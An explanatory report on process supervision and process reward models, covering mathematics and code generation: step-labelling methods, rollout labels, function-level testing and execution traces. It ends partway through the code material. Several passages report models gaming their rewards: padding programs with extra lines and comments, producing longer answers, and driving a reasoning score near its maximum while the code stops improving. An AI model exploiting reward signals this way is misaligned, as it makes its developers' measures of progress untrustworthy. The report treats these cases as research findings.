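# Process supervision beyond mathematics in code, science and agent tasks

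## What process supervision is and why mathematics suited it

Process supervision trains or checks an AI model using feedback on the intermediate steps of its work. Outcome supervision, which is more common, uses feedback on the final result only. The difference matters most for large language models because they tackle hard problems by writing out a chain of reasoning or taking a series of actions, and one mistake can spoil the result. Researchers developed most of the methods on mathematics problems between 2022 and 2024 and have since tried them in fields far from it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews applications ranging from code to robotics.

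In this report, the policy is the model that writes the solution or takes the actions. A step is the unit that gets its own label, usually a line or short paragraph of reasoning in mathematics. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Both are normally language models retrained to output a score. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error.

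### One wrong step

Suppose Mia buys four pens at 3 dollars each and two notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model answers:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 24 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 24 = 26 dollars.

Outcome supervision compares the solution's answer, 26, with the correct answer, 28, and marks the whole solution incorrect. That label doesn't show that the error is in step 3, so an ORM has to infer from many such examples where solutions tend to go wrong. Process supervision marks steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 incorrect.

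Step 4 is awkward to label because its subtraction is correct but starts from a false number. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) stopped labelling at the first error. This also kept its comparison with outcome supervision fair, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard test of error-finding, follows the same convention. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error, if there was one, and a model under test has to find it.

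### Where step labels come from

The obvious way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had human labellers judge each step of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also moved towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. To save money, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The team estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

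Even so, annotation is slow and needs skill. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and kept a solution only if three of up to five agreed on it. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took people out of the loop with what this reference calls rollout labelling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and counted the successes:

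*step label = continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ continuations sampled*

If a model samples eight continuations of Mia's problem after step 2 and seven reach the correct answer of 28, the label for step 2 is 7/8, or 0.875. Wang and colleagues call this soft estimation. Their hard version assigns a label of 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so step 2 gets a 1.

If we sample eight continuations from step 3, where the total is already wrong, seven might carry the 24 forward and answer 26, while one re-adds the numbers and gets 28. The soft label of 0.125 looks sensible, but the hard label is 1, which wrongly marks the step as correct. This is a weakness of the method. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with 160 steps they had labelled by hand, accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and then declined as they sampled more, apparently because of lucky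 recoveries like this one.

The remaining source of step labels is a judge model, a language model prompted to read the solution and point to the first bad step. This takes far less computation than finishing every partial solution eight times. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked a small sample of a judge's labels by hand for *VersaPRM*, a project prompted by the poor transfer of mathematical PRMs to other subjects. They agreed with 83% of its "all steps correct" verdicts. After they removed both the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes, but it suggests that a judge model may rely heavily on a known answer.

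*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the sources of labels by training PRMs on each and testing them on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into a score out of 100. Training on 264,000 samples with human labels gave a score of 56.5. Training on a shared set of 860,000 samples gave 46.5 with judge labels and 40.1 with rollout labels. The team then kept only the solutions on which the judge and the rollouts agreed about the location of the error. This removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest gave roughly the same score as training on the judge labels alone.

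Later work has mixed the sources of step labels further. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge model on rollout labels, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. According to *LeanPRM*, people and sampled continuations were still the main sources of step labels in late 2026. Good labels still help. In the ProcessBench results of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest model is the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, which was trained on a large set of step labels, while a model trained on pseudo-labels does very badly.

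### Validity, promise and progress

Part of the disagreement between label sources comes from the fact that they measure different things. Validity is whether a step is true and follows from what came before. Promise is the chance of success from the point the step has reached, which is what rollouts estimate. Progress is how much the step changed that chance:

*progress = promise after the step − promise before it*

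Unlike a step's validity, its promise and progress depend on which model continues the solution, since a strong model can recover from positions where a weak one cannot.

A step can easily have one of these properties without the others. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model restating the question, which is valid but makes no progress. Mia's step 3 is invalid, but its promise stays high if the policy is good at rechecking its sums. A correct algebraic expansion that leaves thirty terms is valid but may lower the promise, because the policy can no longer work out how to continue. A false guess that happens to suggest the right method makes progress without being valid.

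A high chance of success after a step doesn't mean that the step helped. For example, one step might lower the chance from 0.90 to 0.85, while a step in a different attempt raises it from 0.05 to 0.25. A search that keeps the positions most likely to succeed will keep the first step and drop the second, even though only the second helped. Setlur and colleagues therefore argue for rewarding progress, which is the change in the chance of success that a step produces. They also argue for measuring progress with a different model from the one being trained, partly because progress measured with the model being trained adds nothing to ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning. Searching with such scores was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model (ORM).

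Zhang and colleagues argue instead that a process reward model (PRM) should judge whether the current step is correct, and that training it on the chance of future success only adds noise. The two positions conflict less than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues want to catch errors, while the other group wants to guide a search. For agents, which are models that act in an environment such as a web browser, a correct step is hard even to define. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button but can immediately undo the mistake with the back button. They score actions by promise and progress instead of correctness.

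The mathematical literature was itself imprecise about what makes a step correct. The "positive" label in PRM800K requires both validity and progress. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that step correctness had no formal definition and offers one, under which the answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. A step then counts as correct whenever at least one correct solution contains it, which is the label that hard rollout estimation would give with unlimited sampling. Real solutions can violate this definition, and do so more often on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

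### From step scores to a chosen answer

Ranking whole solutions requires reducing a PRM's step scores to one number. If a PRM gives Mia's four steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.40, the minimum is 0.10, the average is 0.61 and the last-step score is 0.40. The average looks like a poor choice because two high scores largely offset the low score of a fatal step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives about 0.04 here, and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. The product puts longer solutions at a slight disadvantage, but this hardly mattered in their tests, where they solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

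How step scores are combined matters more when the labels come from rollouts. Each score then already predicts the outcome of the whole solution, so the scores depend on one another and multiplying them makes little sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score worked best for process reward models trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or judge labels.

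There are several ways to pick an answer from N sampled solutions. Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest score. Majority voting takes the commonest answer and needs no reward model, which makes it the baseline to beat. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores behind each answer and takes the largest total. The three can disagree completely. Suppose six solutions to Mia's problem come back as follows:

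| Answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 28 | 0.6, 0.7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Majority voting picks 26, best-of-N picks 30, and weighted majority voting picks 28.

Best-of-N results count only final answers, so a gain is decent evidence that a PRM can choose answers but rather weak evidence that it can find errors. A PRM that gives high scores to bad reasoning behind a right answer does well on this measure. When Zhang and colleagues used their three PRMs as best-of-8 selectors on seven benchmarks, the order from ProcessBench was reversed, with rollout labels at 65.9%, judge labels at 65.3% and human labels at 64.9%. All three scored below majority voting, at 66.2%. In several publicly released PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had shifted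 towards judging answers, much as an ORM does.

### The mathematics years

Early comparisons of process and outcome supervision gave mixed results. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison in 2022, on GSM8K. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions and 23.5% for one trained almost entirely on final answers. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the first model's contained a bad step, against 19.8% of the second's. In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and far more labels, and found that process supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of training data they tried. Wang and colleagues then used rollout labels for reinforcement learning, which raised a small model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM. By late 2024 there were doubts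 about automatically labelled PRMs. Setlur and colleagues put their usual gain over ORMs at only 1 to 2%, and on ProcessBench the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 31.5, against 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

### What made mathematics convenient

All of this work relied on three conditions that are easy to meet in mathematics. First, most of the problems have a short answer that a program can check. Developers need such an answer to count successful continuations and to give a judge model a reference. Second, a competent reader can judge a step from the text alone. Seeing that 12 + 10 is not 24 requires no laboratory, patient file or running program. Third, a half-finished solution is only text, so a developer needs only computation to copy it eight times and continue each copy, and the continuations don't interfere with one another.

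Mathematics does not always meet these conditions. A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, which is one reason to use a proof checker. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore sort individual tasks instead of whole subjects. Short-answer mathematics and executable code allow easy automatic checks, fully open-ended writing often allows none, and many tasks fall in between.

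Code usually has tests for the finished program, but it is often hard to tell from a single line whether it is correct, and a half-written program may not run. In medicine, judging a step can require guidelines, evidence and facts about the patient that are not in the text, and many cases have no single answer to check against. An agent changes its environment, so sampling eight continuations from one step means restoring that environment eight times, which takes a lot of work at best and is impossible after an irreversible action such as sending an email.

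## Labelling lines of code by testing their completions

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its output with the expected result. Tests make outcome supervision easy. A developer samples a program from a model, runs the tests, and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. But on problems the model can't yet solve, every program gets a 0, whether it has one wrong comparison or makes no sense at all, and the reward doesn't show where the error is.

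Giving programs partial credit for the share of tests they pass doesn't seem to help much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with an all-or-nothing reward. Across four combinations of model and training algorithm, partial credit changed the rate of fully correct programs by between +0.3 and −2.2 percentage points. In one of their examples, a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time earned more credit than a program with a better approach and a fixable bug.

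Dai, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance and Oregon State University had already tried a more precise method in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024). They treated each line of code as a step and trained a PRM to score it.

### Searching for the first bad line

Unit tests need a whole program, so they can't check a line on its own. Dai and colleagues got round this with rollout labelling. They cut a program off after a given line, had the policy write up to 20 different endings, and ran the tests on each completed program. As in Math-Shepherd's hard labelling, they labelled the prefix (everything up to the cut) correct if any completion passed every test, and incorrect otherwise.

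Testing completions after every line would be slow, so they used binary search, which halves the range of suspect lines each time. In their example, a five-line program, the search starts in the middle, cutting after line 3. At least one completion passes, so lines 1 to 3 are labelled +1 and any error must come later. The next cut is after line 4. Every completion fails, so lines 4 and 5 are labelled −1. The search takes at most 40 completions, while testing all five prefixes could take 100. A program of 17 lines, about the average in their data, needs at most five cuts.

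The shortcut is sound in principle because a good prefix can never follow a bad one. If some ending turns the first four lines into a working program, then line 4 followed by that ending does the same for the first three. But the shortcut depends on correct labels, and testing 20 completions can't guarantee them.

### Good lines that fail twenty times

Suppose the first three lines of a program are fine and the policy completes them successfully 10% of the time. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Binary search makes this error worse because, after wrongly rejecting line 3, it tests only earlier lines and labels lines 4 and 5 −1 without testing them.

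Dai and colleagues give an example in which the search seems to mislabel a line. The task is to find the shortest password that doesn't appear inside any string on a list. The search accepts a helper function but rejects the next line, which only names a new function and can hardly have ruled out a solution. Their trained PRM gave that line +0.87 and the following one +0.93, and its scores turned negative only where the faulty logic began. A PRM can evidently average out some of the noise in its labels, although one example doesn't show how often this happens.

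The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. A later line can overwrite a wrong variable or redefine a broken function, so a prefix containing a real mistake may still lead to a passing program. Like other rollout labels, these measure how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct result, which depends on the model that completes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this dependence as label noise and uses a judge model to look for places where a completion corrected an earlier mistake. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) treats whole functions, rather than lines, as steps and corrects their labels using the final test results, which are more reliable.

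### From line scores to a reward

Dai and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second model, the value function, to predict how much more reward a partly written program will earn. If the result is better than predicted, PPO makes the choices that led to it more likely.

They added the PRM's score to the reward at the end of each line, so that the policy got feedback throughout the program. They also started the value function as a copy of the PRM. This makes sense because a model trained to predict whether a prefix can still lead to a passing program is already close to a value function.

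The line scores counted for much less than the tests. Their weight was 0.25 if the program failed and 0.025 if it passed. The team also scaled the scores to keep each program's total line score between −1 and +1, so a failing program could earn at most 0.25, which was always less than the 0.975 or more that a passing program earned. The weight was smaller after a pass because the policy has little more to learn from the PRM by then but could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

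### Gains on easy and medium problems

The team tested two models of similar size, the public Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's own Doubao-Lite. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed after training on test results alone and after training that also used the PRM in both ways. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench has newer and generally harder problems.

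| Benchmark | Qwen, tests only | Qwen, with PRM | Doubao, tests only | Doubao, with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 74.3 | 65.1 | 70.9 |
| MBPP | 62.4 | 65.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| – easy | 60.9 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| – medium | 13.7 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| – hard | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

These gains are modest. LiveCodeBench had 612 problems at the time, so Qwen's 2.6-point gain is about 16 problems. Most of that gain came from starting the value function from the PRM, which scored 29.6 without any line rewards, while line rewards alone scored 28.5. For Doubao-Lite, line rewards alone did better, scoring 28.9 against 28.2 for the value function alone.

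Results on the hard problems barely improved, which is disappointing because zero rewards are most common there. The labelling method is a likely cause. If the policy almost never solves a problem, it almost never completes a good prefix correctly either, so the search rejects good and bad lines alike.

The effect of data selection fits this explanation. When Dai and colleagues trained the PRM on all the data they had collected, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2 it reached without a PRM. The full set included programs in which the search had found no good prefix, so even an opening line that only reads the input was labelled −1. Removing the problems where every program was like this raised the score to 27.8. The best score, 29.8, came from keeping only the programs that failed after a good prefix, which are the only ones whose labels mark a point where the program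 went wrong. They made up less than half of the data.

The PRM's effect also depended on the length of the response. It helped consistently above 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and made no difference or did slight harm below that. The average response in the data was about twice that length, at roughly 210 tokens. The team suggests that on short programs a PRM acts much like a biased ORM and adds little, because the policy has already explored such problems well.

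### Extra lines and comments

The policy soon found ways to raise its reward without writing better code. The first was to write more lines. Each line with a positive score added to the total, so ten lines scoring 0.9 would earn 9 and twenty would earn 18. Dai and colleagues fixed this by dividing by the number of lines:

*reward for a line = PRM score at that line ÷ number of lines in the response*

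The second way was to add comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. They are easier to write than correct code. A comment can't break a program, so one placed before the first error normally counts as correct. Take a failing program with five lines scored +1 and five scored −1. Its average is 0, but ten comments at the top would raise it to 0.5. The team therefore gave comments a neutral label of 0 when training the PRM, so that the same ten comments would leave the average at 0.

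In theory, a policy could still improve a bad program's score slightly by adding neutral comments. A program with five good lines and fifteen bad ones averages −0.5, and twenty neutral comments would raise the average to −0.25. The low weight on the line scores limits what a policy could gain this way.

Padding also occurs outside code. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model find the first mistake in each failed solution, then gave the part before it more credit than the part after. In mathematics, when they gave that first part as much credit as a correct solution, the average answer grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Their final version does not apply the full penalty to the correct part, but gives it no extra reward.

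### Whether good tests make step labels less necessary

ProcessBench showed that a solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Dai and colleagues argue that this is much less of a problem in code, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several unit tests. In their view, a code PRM should guide the policy while its programs are still failing, and isn't needed to verify the steps of a program that already passes.

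This labelling method depends on the tests, which are often weaker than they look. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public training collections in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution, though that is a strict standard. But *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which has models repair faulty programs, found that only 4 of the 216 repairs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the reference were wrong.

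Weak tests also did little measurable harm to training in two studies. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares rewards from MBPP's original three tests per problem with rewards from roughly a hundred. After 400 training steps, training with the stronger tests gave a score 0.2 points higher, well within the margin of error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that, for agents that fix bugs in real software, strengthening the tests to catch more wrong fixes made no detectable difference to later performance. So far the evidence favours Dai's position on outcome rewards.

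Line labels are more vulnerable to weak tests than labels for finished programs, because a prefix counts as correct if any one of 20 completions passes. If each wrong completion had a 2% chance of passing the tests, and the chances were independent, a prefix that no completion could rescue would be labelled correct about a third of the time. A test suite that is good enough to reward finished programs may therefore be too weak for labelling lines.

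### Labels from altered lines

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRLCoder, which labels lines without sampling completions. It starts from a correct program and has a stronger model rewrite one line at a time, either changing what the line does or expressing the same thing differently. It then runs the tests on the program with the new line in place, and labels the line positive if they pass and negative if they don't. Some plainly wrong lines passed MBPP's three tests, so the team had a model write more tests.

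PRLCoder needs only one test run to label each altered line, and each label points to a known change. But it tests only whether a line works with the existing ending, whereas Dai and colleagues test whether any ending can make the line work. If the altered line renames a variable, the rest of the program breaks and the line gets a negative label, even though it would work in a program that used the new name throughout. The mistakes also come from the stronger model rather than the policy, though Ye's team found that the two sets of errors overlapped considerably.

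The resulting PRM recognised 84% of positive lines in held-out data but only 65% of negative ones. Using it as the reward for CodeT5+, a small model with 770 million parameters, raised the share of correct programs on the extended MBPP from 18.0% to 18.7%. The gain was larger when the model had 80 attempts at each problem, with the share solved at least once rising from 60.3% to 63.8%. One outcome-based rival did better than the PRM with a single attempt (20.1%) but worse with 80 (57.9%). Ye and colleagues present these results as a clear win for process supervision. That claim seems too strong for a test set of 100 problems, especially as the reward models had different training data. Their results do agree with Dai's on the effect of length. With 80 attempts, the gain was 9.6 points on the problems with the longest reference solutions and 1.1 points on those with the shortest.

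### Rewarding reasoning only when the program passes

Many models now write out their reasoning before the code, so developers can score the reasoning too. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to do this in *ReCode*, an approach they first called Posterior-GRPO. A large model wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and one with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. It gives the reasoning a single score, so it provides feedback on the process but not on separate steps.

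The main idea is in how the score enters the reward:

*reward = format + tests passed + (reasoning score, only if all tests pass)*

The format term gives a point for laying out the answer correctly. When the team removed the condition and added the reasoning score for every program, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the code stopped improving. Scaling the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict condition. With the strict condition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across the coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on tests and format alone.

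The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several programs for each problem and learns from differences in their rewards. When all the programs pass, their test results are the same, but the reasoning score can still separate careful solutions from sloppy ones. The strict rule switches that score off when they all fail, so GRPO still has no differences to learn from. ReCode therefore does not address the problem that Dai's team set out to solve. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 9.8 points on easy problems, 5.7 on medium ones and none on hard ones.

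It's also unclear what the reward model has learned. Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, and the reward model picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored only 63.7%, so the task is hard, but a judge this unreliable would be risky to use without tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, concludes from all three projects that process rewards in code should be used only as a supplement and kept tied to the final tests.

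### Finding the error without sampling completions

Completions take a lot of compute. For Qwen, Dai and colleagues sampled 20 programs for each of about 30,000 problems, or some 600,000 programs, and locating the error in a failed one could take up to 100 completions. Their comparison doesn't count this compute against the PRM. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did count it for a similar method in mathematics, using small models. Step rewards from sampled continuations were 1.5 points ahead after an equal number of training updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated, and the step rewards finished 14.3 points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. Singh's team sampled new continuations at every update, while Dai's labelled its data once and reused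 the PRM, so the disadvantage in code could be much smaller, though nobody has shown that it is zero.

Using a judge model is one way to avoid testing many completions. Han and colleagues tried their first-mistake method on both mathematics and code, with two student models and three teachers. They compared it with a version in which the teacher only judged whether the whole solution was right. Averaged over the six student-teacher pairings, scores were higher with the first-mistake method, by 2.1 points in mathematics and 0.75 in code. Scores in code were less than half as high as in mathematics, so the relative gains are fairly close, at just under 4% and about 3%.

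Code also offers evidence that ordinary written mathematics lacks, because a developer can watch a program run. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, run a failed program alongside a correct one on the first test it fails. A language model compares the two records to find the earliest point at which the programs' internal values differ, and training applies the whole penalty to the code responsible. The method scored 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% for ordinary GRPO, and took 18% longer to train. The policy also received hints about the correct program's structure, which the ordinary version did not, but most of the gain disappeared when the penalty fell on randomly chosen code. The method needs a correct program with roughly the same structure as the failed one, and only about 35% of the sampled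 programs were close enough to working for the comparison to apply.

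## Checking functions and intermediate program states by running them

Most lines of code are hard to test on their own. A line such as `total = total + price` needs a loop around it and values for both variables, and whether it is right depends on how later lines use the total. A model can write the rest of the program so that the line can be tested, but then the label depends partly on that model. A function, which is a named block of code that takes inputs and returns a result, is easier to test. A developer can call it with chosen inputs and check the result, even if the rest of the program is wrong.

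Splitting a program into functions also gives fewer steps than treating every line as a step, which can produce hundreds per program, as Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *FunPRM*. They prompt a model to organise its code into functions, with the main function first and its helpers after it, and train a PRM to score each one. They don't test the functions separately. As in DreamPRM-Code, they start with rollout labels and correct them using test results for finished programs. They train the PRM briefly on the current labels, check how well it then predicts which finished programs pass, and shift the labels in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

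The team used this PRM to pick the best of eight programs that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems. Its picks solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 79.4% for an ORM, 78.1% for a PRM that scores lines, and 77.1% for o4-mini without selection. The lead over the ORM is two problems, so this is only weak evidence that functions make good steps.

### Testing each function separately

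Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, ran tests on every function they could. Their method, Step-KTODER, starts from APPS and TACO, two public collections of programming problems with known solutions. A strong coding model rewrites each solution as several functions, and the team keeps the rewrite only if it still passes the problem's original tests. About 89% of the APPS solutions passed, but only 44% of the TACO solutions did.

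The strong model then proposes four to six small inputs for each function, including edge cases such as an empty list. The expected outputs come from running the reference version of the function, so the model can't introduce an error by miscalculating them. About 83% of testable functions had at least one valid test, and those functions had between five and six on average.

Next, the team removes the code inside the functions, leaving their names, inputs and descriptions, and has the model it is training complete the program eight times. The team runs the original tests on each completed program to give it an outcome label. To label a single function, the team puts it into the reference program, where all the other functions work, and runs that function's tests. Preparing the data for a model with 3 billion parameters took about 78 GPU-hours, more than half of them for generating tests.

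### One faulty function out of three

Suppose the task is to find the longest palindrome in a list of words, ignoring capital letters. The reference program has three functions, and the model fills them in like this:

| Function | What the model wrote | Its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| `clean` | Puts a word into lower case | Pass |
| `is_palindrome` | Checks only that the first and last letters match | Fail on "river" |
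| `longest_palindrome` | Calls the other two and keeps the longest match | Pass |

Given "Noon" and "river", the program returns "river", so it fails the original tests, and outcome supervision marks all three functions as bad. Testing each function inside the model's own program wouldn't isolate the error either, because `longest_palindrome` calls the faulty `is_palindrome` and would also fail. When `longest_palindrome` is tested with the reference helpers instead, it passes, and only `is_palindrome` gets a negative label.

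The usual way to train on such comparisons is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of a better and a worse program for the same problem. Step-KTODER builds on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each program. The team keeps up to one passing and one failing program per problem, but doesn't have to pair them. For the whole program, and again for each function, training uses the quantity

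*r = log (probability under the model being trained ÷ probability under the original model)*

It pushes r up for code with a good label and down for code with a bad one. The two kinds of feedback add up:

*total loss = whole-program loss + (sum of function losses ÷ number of functions)*

If fewer than two functions have usable tests, the second term drops out, because a single function's label would mostly repeat the program's label.

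Nechnech and colleagues describe the correct functions in a failed program as preserved, which slightly overstates the effect. Under their formula, when a program has three functions, each function's own label initially has a third of the weight of the program's label. In the palindrome program, training therefore still pushes the two correct functions down, at about two-thirds of the usual strength, compared with four-thirds for the faulty one.

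### Gains over whole-program feedback

The fairest comparison is with KTO trained on the same programs without the function labels. The clearest differences were on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that use many software libraries. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | BigCodeBench Hard, KTO | BigCodeBench Hard, Step-KTODER | LiveCodeBench, KTO | LiveCodeBench, Step-KTODER |
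|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 11.5 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of up to 11.5%, but BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so each model solved one or two more. Still, Step-KTODER beat KTO on both benchmarks in each of three training runs of the 3B model, by averages of 1.5 and 1.4 points. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods' averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

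A repair experiment gives better evidence that the labels mark real faults. Replacing the negatively labelled functions with their reference versions fixed 74.9% of failed programs that contained both good and bad functions. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing positively labelled functions fixed 1.2%.

Sometimes the two kinds of label disagree. The 3B model's training data had about 1,400 cases where a program passed the original tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. One was a scheduling program that could underestimate the time needed when there were many tasks, a bug the original tests missed. When the team ignored the function labels wherever the two disagreed, nearly all of the gain disappeared. But a model trained on function labels alone solved only 10.0% of BigCodeBench Hard, less than one trained with KTO.

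The team also tried labels from a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, which saw each function with its tests and predicted whether it would pass. The judge correctly rejected 94% of the failing functions but accepted only 52% of the passing ones. Training on its labels produced a score of 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 11.5% for training without function labels. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model and a stronger judge might do much better, but when the tests are already written, running them is the obvious choice.

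*SciWalker* (2026) uses the same kind of check directly as a reinforcement learning reward. It splits a scientific programming problem into parts and gives each part a reward of 1 if it passes all its own tests and 0 otherwise, whatever happens in later parts.

### Values inside a running program

Function tests check only what a function returns. The interpreter that runs the code can also record a trace of every statement it executes and the value of every variable at each step. These traces can serve as step labels without human annotation or sampled continuations.

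Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turn traces into questions for a model that is reading a program. Which statement runs next? What value does this variable now have, and of what type? The reward gives equal weight to predicting the program's final output and to the share of up to ten such questions answered correctly. (A related method, *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), has the model predict what print statements inserted into a program will show.)

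A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 80.8% on tests of code reasoning, compared with 76.3% when the reward covered only inputs and final outputs. About two-thirds of that difference came from one measure, predicting the execution path, which is very close to what the training rewarded. Prediction of final outputs improved by only one or two points.

To test whether practice at reading code helps a model write it, Tang and colleagues gave both versions further training on ordinary unit tests and compared them on code generation. The version that had learned from traces averaged 57.1%, against 54.9% for the other and 53.9% for a model trained on unit tests alone. On LiveCodeBench's medium problems, it scored 18.4%, against 14.4% and 13.5%. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to writing code, though the labels did not cover any code the model wrote itself.

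Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, use execution traces to reward reasoning in ordinary prose. They rewrite Codeforces programming contest problems as stories to be solved in words. In one, an archivist has to join the fragments zb, f, z, qk and q into the alphabetically earliest string. For each story, a language model adds print statements at important points in a program that solved the original problem. Running the program produces the correct intermediate values, such as the sorted order f, qk, q, zb, z and the joined string fqkqzbz.

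The team calls its reward Code-Instrumented Reward:

*reward = checkpoints the response reaches correctly ÷ checkpoints in the reference solution*

A response that sorts the fragments correctly but joins them incorrectly might reach two of three checkpoints and receive 0.67, where a binary reward would give 0. The checkpoint values are exact, but according to the paper's appendix, a small judge model, Qwen3-4B, reads the response and decides how far it got. The judge can make mistakes in matching the response to the checkpoints, so the reward still depends on a fallible neural network, although the team presents it as needing none.

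The team compared four rewards by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the story problems. The figures are average scores, and the general reasoning average includes the held-out stories.

| Reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Held-out stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 | 41.2 |
| Binary, final answer only | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Code-Instrumented Reward | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
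| PRM trained on PRM800K | 61.4 | 67.4 | 45.2 | 43.8 |
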